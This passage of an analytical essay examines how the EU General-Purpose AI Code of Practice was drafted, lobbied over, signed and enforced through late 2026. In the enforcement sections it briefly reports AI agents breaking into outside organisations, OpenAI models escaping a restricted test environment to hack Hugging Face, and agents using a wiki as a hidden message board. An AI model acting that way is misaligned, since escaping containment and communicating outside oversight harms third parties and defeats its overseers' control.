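| Delete the rules on storing and accessing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | No, but companies may use equivalent safeguards |

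The providers lost some of the points they cared about most. They had called deep and unrestricted access for outside evaluators "a red line", but the final Code still provides for access to a model's internal workings where appropriate.

The matches also don't prove that lobbying caused the changes. The chairs received 336 submissions on the second draft, and other respondents may have made the same requests. According to the joint paper, its comments on discrimination answered a question in the chairs' feedback form, so the chairs already had doubts. The yearly assessment was in the first draft, before the chairs shortened the interval to six months. Proposals from critics of industry have matches too. The 20-business-day search for evaluators is almost exactly the four-week search that Soder and Oueslati had proposed in March.

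In their notes to the second draft, however, the chairs themselves wrote that they had made two changes, moving the reporting deadline and easing the publication rules, in response to providers' concerns. This is the best evidence for Uuk's first charge, though he and Caroli did not cite it. It shows that industry feedback weakened these provisions, but not that the chairs acted improperly, since they had invited feedback from everyone.

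The chairs described the later revisions as simplification. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), they said they had focused on streamlining the structure, clarifying the text and adding essential details. They dropped the performance indicators that had accompanied many measures and said they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. The number of commitments on systemic risk fell from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the third and 10 in the final Code. Some of this reduction came from merging commitments, so the count is a poor measure of how demanding the rules are.

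They also appealed to proportionality, the principle that a measure should not be more burdensome than its benefits justify. The principle was already in the first draft in November 2024, so it was not a late excuse. It plausibly explains the fewer assessments and shorter public reports. It explains less well why discrimination was dropped from the mandatory list, since proportionality could have justified a lighter assessment of that risk instead.

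### Who had access to the drafters

The chairs listed the provider workshops among the key features of the process. The dispute is about whether the workshops gave the companies an unfair advantage.

Drawing on interviews and lobbying papers, the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded in April 2025 that industry pressure had weakened the Code's rules on advanced AI. Kroet reports in the Euronews article *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that they found 15 US technology companies had taken part in the workshops, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. Other participants in the wider meetings were mostly limited to voting for questions and comments with emojis on Slido, an online platform. The watchdogs said that the companies "enjoyed structural advantages".

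Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied that anyone was favoured, telling Euronews that all participants could engage "through the same channels". That is hard to reconcile with workshops that only providers could attend. A better defence is that the written consultations were open to every participant and that the chairs planned additional workshops for civil society in the last round. Caroli and Uuk do not mention those plans.

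They reasonably concede that the workshops were understandable. The chairs needed to know whether companies could carry out a measure, and only the companies could describe their own systems in detail. But a company that calls a measure unworkable has a stake in whether it is adopted, and civil society groups were not at the workshops to question the claim.

Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more serious allegation in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a principal adviser at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati worked on AI governance at The Future Society, a non-profit. They wrote on 30 June that a few leading US companies had held bilateral meetings and received "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". Such access would be a bigger advantage than an extra workshop, because a company could object to exact wording that others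 had not seen and so could not defend. The article gives no dates, documents or named sources for the claim, although Nemitz's career makes it more credible than an outsider's suspicion.

Nemitz and Oueslati also explain why the Commission might have listened to industry. A voluntary code looks like a failure if the largest companies refuse to sign it, so each could demand concessions in return for signing. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, months before the text was final.

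The US government added to the pressure. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that tighter rules on American technology companies would be a "terrible mistake". In April, the Commission confirmed that it had received a letter from the US Mission to the EU objecting to the Code. Kroet does not report which provisions the letter criticised, so it cannot be linked to any particular change from her account. Caroli and Uuk blamed criticism from American companies and the Trump administration for part of the delay in publishing the Code, a more cautious claim than that Washington changed the text. They also wrote that the experts and the AI Office had spent the previous two months trying to accommodate industry's concerns "as much as possible".

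Uuk's own public criticism hardly touched the provisions that became weakest. The July article does not mention discrimination or the publication of model reports, though it cites warnings from lawmakers, whose March letter had been about fundamental rights and democracy. Its only remark on transparency is that companies could improve their published frameworks, which criticizes the companies rather than the Code. The final Code's mandatory list covers all three dangers that he and Tamkivi had singled out in May. Uuk's own taxonomy has a category for discrimination, but he did not defend its place on the mandatory list in either article.

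## How did Uuk judge the finished Code, and how has that judgement held up?

Uuk published his verdict on the finished Code on 10 July 2025, a few hours before the public could read the text. He and his co-author, Laura Caroli, relied on an overview of the final text that participants in the drafting, including the model providers, had seen at the closing plenary on 3 July. Companies, investors and some governments wanted to postpone the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which were due to begin on 2 August. Caroli and Uuk urged the Commission to refuse.

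### The case against delay

They were answering two letters. In one, on 30 June, 33 founders and investors asked the EU to pause the Act. The signatories, who included the start-ups Synthesia and Lovable, wanted time for "a workable implementation plan", according to Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025). They called the Code "incomplete" and wrote that companies "cannot comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form".

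The second letter came on 3 July from the heads of large European companies. They included the chief executives of ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, and they asked for a "two-year clock-stop" (Kroet, 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*). They wanted it for both high-risk uses of AI and general-purpose models. They complained of "unclear, overlapping" regulations (Agence Europe, *European Commission not opening door to generalised "grace period"*) and asked Brussels to put "regulatory quality over speed" (Silicon Canals). Caroli and Uuk count 46 signatories, while Quinn counts 49 in *Tech Leaders Call to 'Stop the Clock' on EU AI Act*.

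Caroli and Uuk reply that the duties come from Articles 53 and 55 of the Act and would apply with or without a code. This correctly answers the claim that no rules existed, but it answers less well the founders' complaint that the rules were unworkable, because the two articles are very general. A company deciding in June how to test its models had only a draft of the Code for guidance.

They also argue that companies had known the starting date since June 2024, when the Act was published. The Act is dated 13 June but appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July, so companies had nearly thirteen months' notice of the date, though they had 23 days' notice of the final Code.

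The article's claim that the Code was ready was correct by the time the article came out. But the founders had written three days before the closing plenary, when it was fair to describe the Code as "still being debated".

Caroli and Uuk's best argument is that postponement would disadvantage firms that had prepared. A company that had hired staff and written procedures for August would have spent money that slower rivals had saved. This argument doesn't depend on how good the Code is, but Caroli and Uuk name no such company in the article and don't estimate how much one might have lost.

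Other parts of the article are more polemical. Caroli and Uuk call some of the criticism "propaganda" and note that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had said three months earlier that regulation was not Europe's problem. His remark shows that one signatory was inconsistent. ASML, Philips and Siemens are better known for using AI in their products than for developing general-purpose models, so they probably had more to fear from the high-risk rules. The article also cites surveys in which large majorities in France, Germany and Spain wanted the Commission to keep to its timetable, but those measure public support, not whether companies were ready.

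Caroli and Uuk attribute the pressure for a delay to companies and the Trump administration, and leave out the European governments that also wanted one. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports that Poland had proposed a possible pause on 5 June and that the Czech Republic had called for one of at least two years. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen had considered a version of the idea. In a letter to the Commission on 9 July, 52 organisations, experts and academics opposed any delay (EDRi, *Open letter*, 2025).

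The Commission kept the August date for general-purpose models. The chief executives had also asked for a delay to the high-risk obligations, and the EU later postponed those to 2027 and 2028, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

### Weakened, but worth applying on time

Uuk could call the Code "substantially weakened" and still want the rules to start on schedule without contradicting himself. The duties were in the Act, and postponing them would not have restored anything the drafters had removed. A delay might well have given companies two more years to ask for further cuts. The article uses the weakening as an argument against delay, since industry had already won concessions.

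The complaint about weakening is harder to reconcile with the article's closing reassurance that the rules "reflect what many companies already do". As evidence, Caroli and Uuk cite the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, which acknowledged at the Paris summit in February 2025 that the Code largely matched industry best practice. The latest version at the time was the second draft. If the Code mostly repeats existing practice, companies have to change little, but it also adds little safety beyond making it harder for them to abandon what they already do. The reassurance is more accurate for written risk frameworks, which many companies had, than for outside testing, which several had not reported.

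Industry read the final text very differently. The technology trade association CCIA said on the day of publication that the Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers", according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025). Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July that Meta would not sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google's Kent Walker said on 30 July that Google would sign, but worried that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe. These objections don't contradict Uuk, because a text can be weaker than its drafts and still require more than companies want to do.

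People who work on AI safety have mostly treated the Code as worth defending. By November 2025, FLI was comparing companies' practices against it. A year later, three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to enforce it in full. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they also warned that its most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

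### Who signed, and whether refusing had a cost

The table gives the position in September 2026, from the European Commission's list.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code (21) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave, AI Studio Delta, Open Hippo |
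| Signed the Safety and Security chapter only | xAI |
| Refused to sign | Meta |

Most of the large American developers signed, and so did Mistral, even though Mensch had signed the letter asking for a delay. No Chinese developer is on the list of the Code's signatories.

xAI's choice is awkward for one of Caroli and Uuk's claims. They had written that the transparency and copyright duties should be feasible for any provider, and that only the willingness was missing. xAI accepted the chapter with the strictest rules and rejected the two that they considered easy. It called the copyright provisions overreach, so it was objecting to their content and not to the effort involved. It still has to show by other means that it complies with the Act on both subjects.

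The article also predicted that companies that did not sign would have to demonstrate their compliance to the regulator, first in a dialogue and only later in an investigation. It argued that threatening not to sign would "ultimately harm a company" by eroding the regulator's trust.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said that the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them for months, and that it had sent the copyright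 questions to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries.

Cooperation seems to have spared companies some formal questions, which supports Uuk's reasoning about trust. But the criteria Virkkunen gave were about how companies had behaved, and she did not mention whether they had signed the Code.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code but still received requests from the AI Office after their AI agents broke into outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered to be insufficient. The evidence about Meta is weaker. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Uuk said he thought the news service MLex had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all received questions.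 Borak's August article for MLex links the three companies to hacking incidents, but that does not show that Meta received questions. If Uuk remembered correctly, Meta, which refused to sign, was treated similarly to the two signatories, and the incidents explain this better than whether each company signed.

Refusing to sign may have had a less visible disadvantage. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, infers from the requests that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed or to comply with the Code's three chapters in another way. If so, companies that refused still have to address what the Code covers, but without the simpler way to prove compliance that signatories have. He also describes the AI Office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative, which fits Uuk's prediction that dialogue would come first.

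### The essay of July 2026

On 20 July 2026, two weeks before the enforcement powers began, Uuk returned to the Code in his essay on ChatGPT and the AI Act. This time he focused less on its contents than on how easily it could be changed. "Whatever its flaws", he wrote, it offered a way to update expectations "without reopening the law". He did not say what the flaws were or repeat the charge that industry had weakened the text, which would have been out of place in an essay defending the Act.

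So far the Code's flexibility has mostly gone unused. In September 2026 the Commission's website still offered the July 2025 version. But the Commission has begun to explain the text. In October it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. According to the study, companies must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The study draws on legal analysis and on practice in other safety-critical industries to give companies a detailed checklist. Such guidance can make expectations more precise without another round of drafting, though the study is not binding.

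A code also cannot extend the law it interprets. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. The New York Times found it unclear whether the Act covers the breach, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Virkkunen says the Act is sufficient, but legal experts disagree about whether it covers such cases. If it does not, the AI Office cannot solve the problem by revising the Code, and legislators would have to change the law, which Uuk hoped to avoid. Some members of the European Parliament have already proposed new provisions on liability for harm caused by AI.

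### Enforcement since August 2026

Uuk withheld a final verdict in his essay, writing that the framework's success would depend on implementation, on the capacity of the institutions and on "political willingness to enforce difficult decisions". The powers he was waiting for include fines, which can reach €15 million even where that exceeds 3% of a company's turnover, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

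| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers began |
| 24 August | The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information |
| 7 September | The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that used an Austrian wiki as a message board |
| 10 September | The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
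| 11 September | A Commission spokesperson said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases |
| 14 October | Virkkunen said publicly that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use |
| By 24 November | The Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their incidents |

Some of this is encouraging for Uuk. The AI Office is asking about the requirement he had defended hardest, including how much access companies give outside evaluators and what they do with outside safety recommendations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also lists threats to fundamental rights among the systemic risks providers must address, alongside the four on the Code's mandatory list. The announcement is not a rule, but it suggests the AI Office does not think the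 law covers only those four risks.

The new powers may also have made companies more forthcoming. In spring 2026 Anthropic, which had signed the Code, declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA about the cyber risks of its Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The Commission replied that it would make sure it had access, if needed, once its powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. By September ENISA had access to a Mythos model. However, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model months before anyone could compel it to.

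The AI Office's capacity looks weaker than Uuk's essay implied. He wrote that the office employed more than 125 people, but that figure covers all its work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began.

The sharpest criticism of the Commission's political will has come from Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Voss accused the Commission of failing to keep pace with AI and said that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like. Uuk's newsletter carried the criticism on 6 October, and he mentioned it again in his interview with Jahangir later that month, attributing it to Voss both times. In his opening overview in the interview, Uuk called the start of the enforcement powers a key milestone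 and listed what had followed, without assessing it.

The evidence so far gives Voss some support, though four months is a short time. By 28 August the AI Office had not pursued any company for misconduct, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026), and the steps known since then are questions, tests and warnings. Cornelißen points out that the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with a company before it orders any measures, so the fact that it had issued no order by early December does not prove that it is unwilling to act.

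The handling of incident reports is more worrying. The Commission would not say when OpenAI filed its report about the wiki. OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known of the episode for weeks before confirming it in public. The Code sets deadlines in days for reporting serious incidents. If the episode counted as serious, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met its deadline without knowing the filing date. In November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where the EU had been affected, so the reports it already had can hardly have given it complete information.
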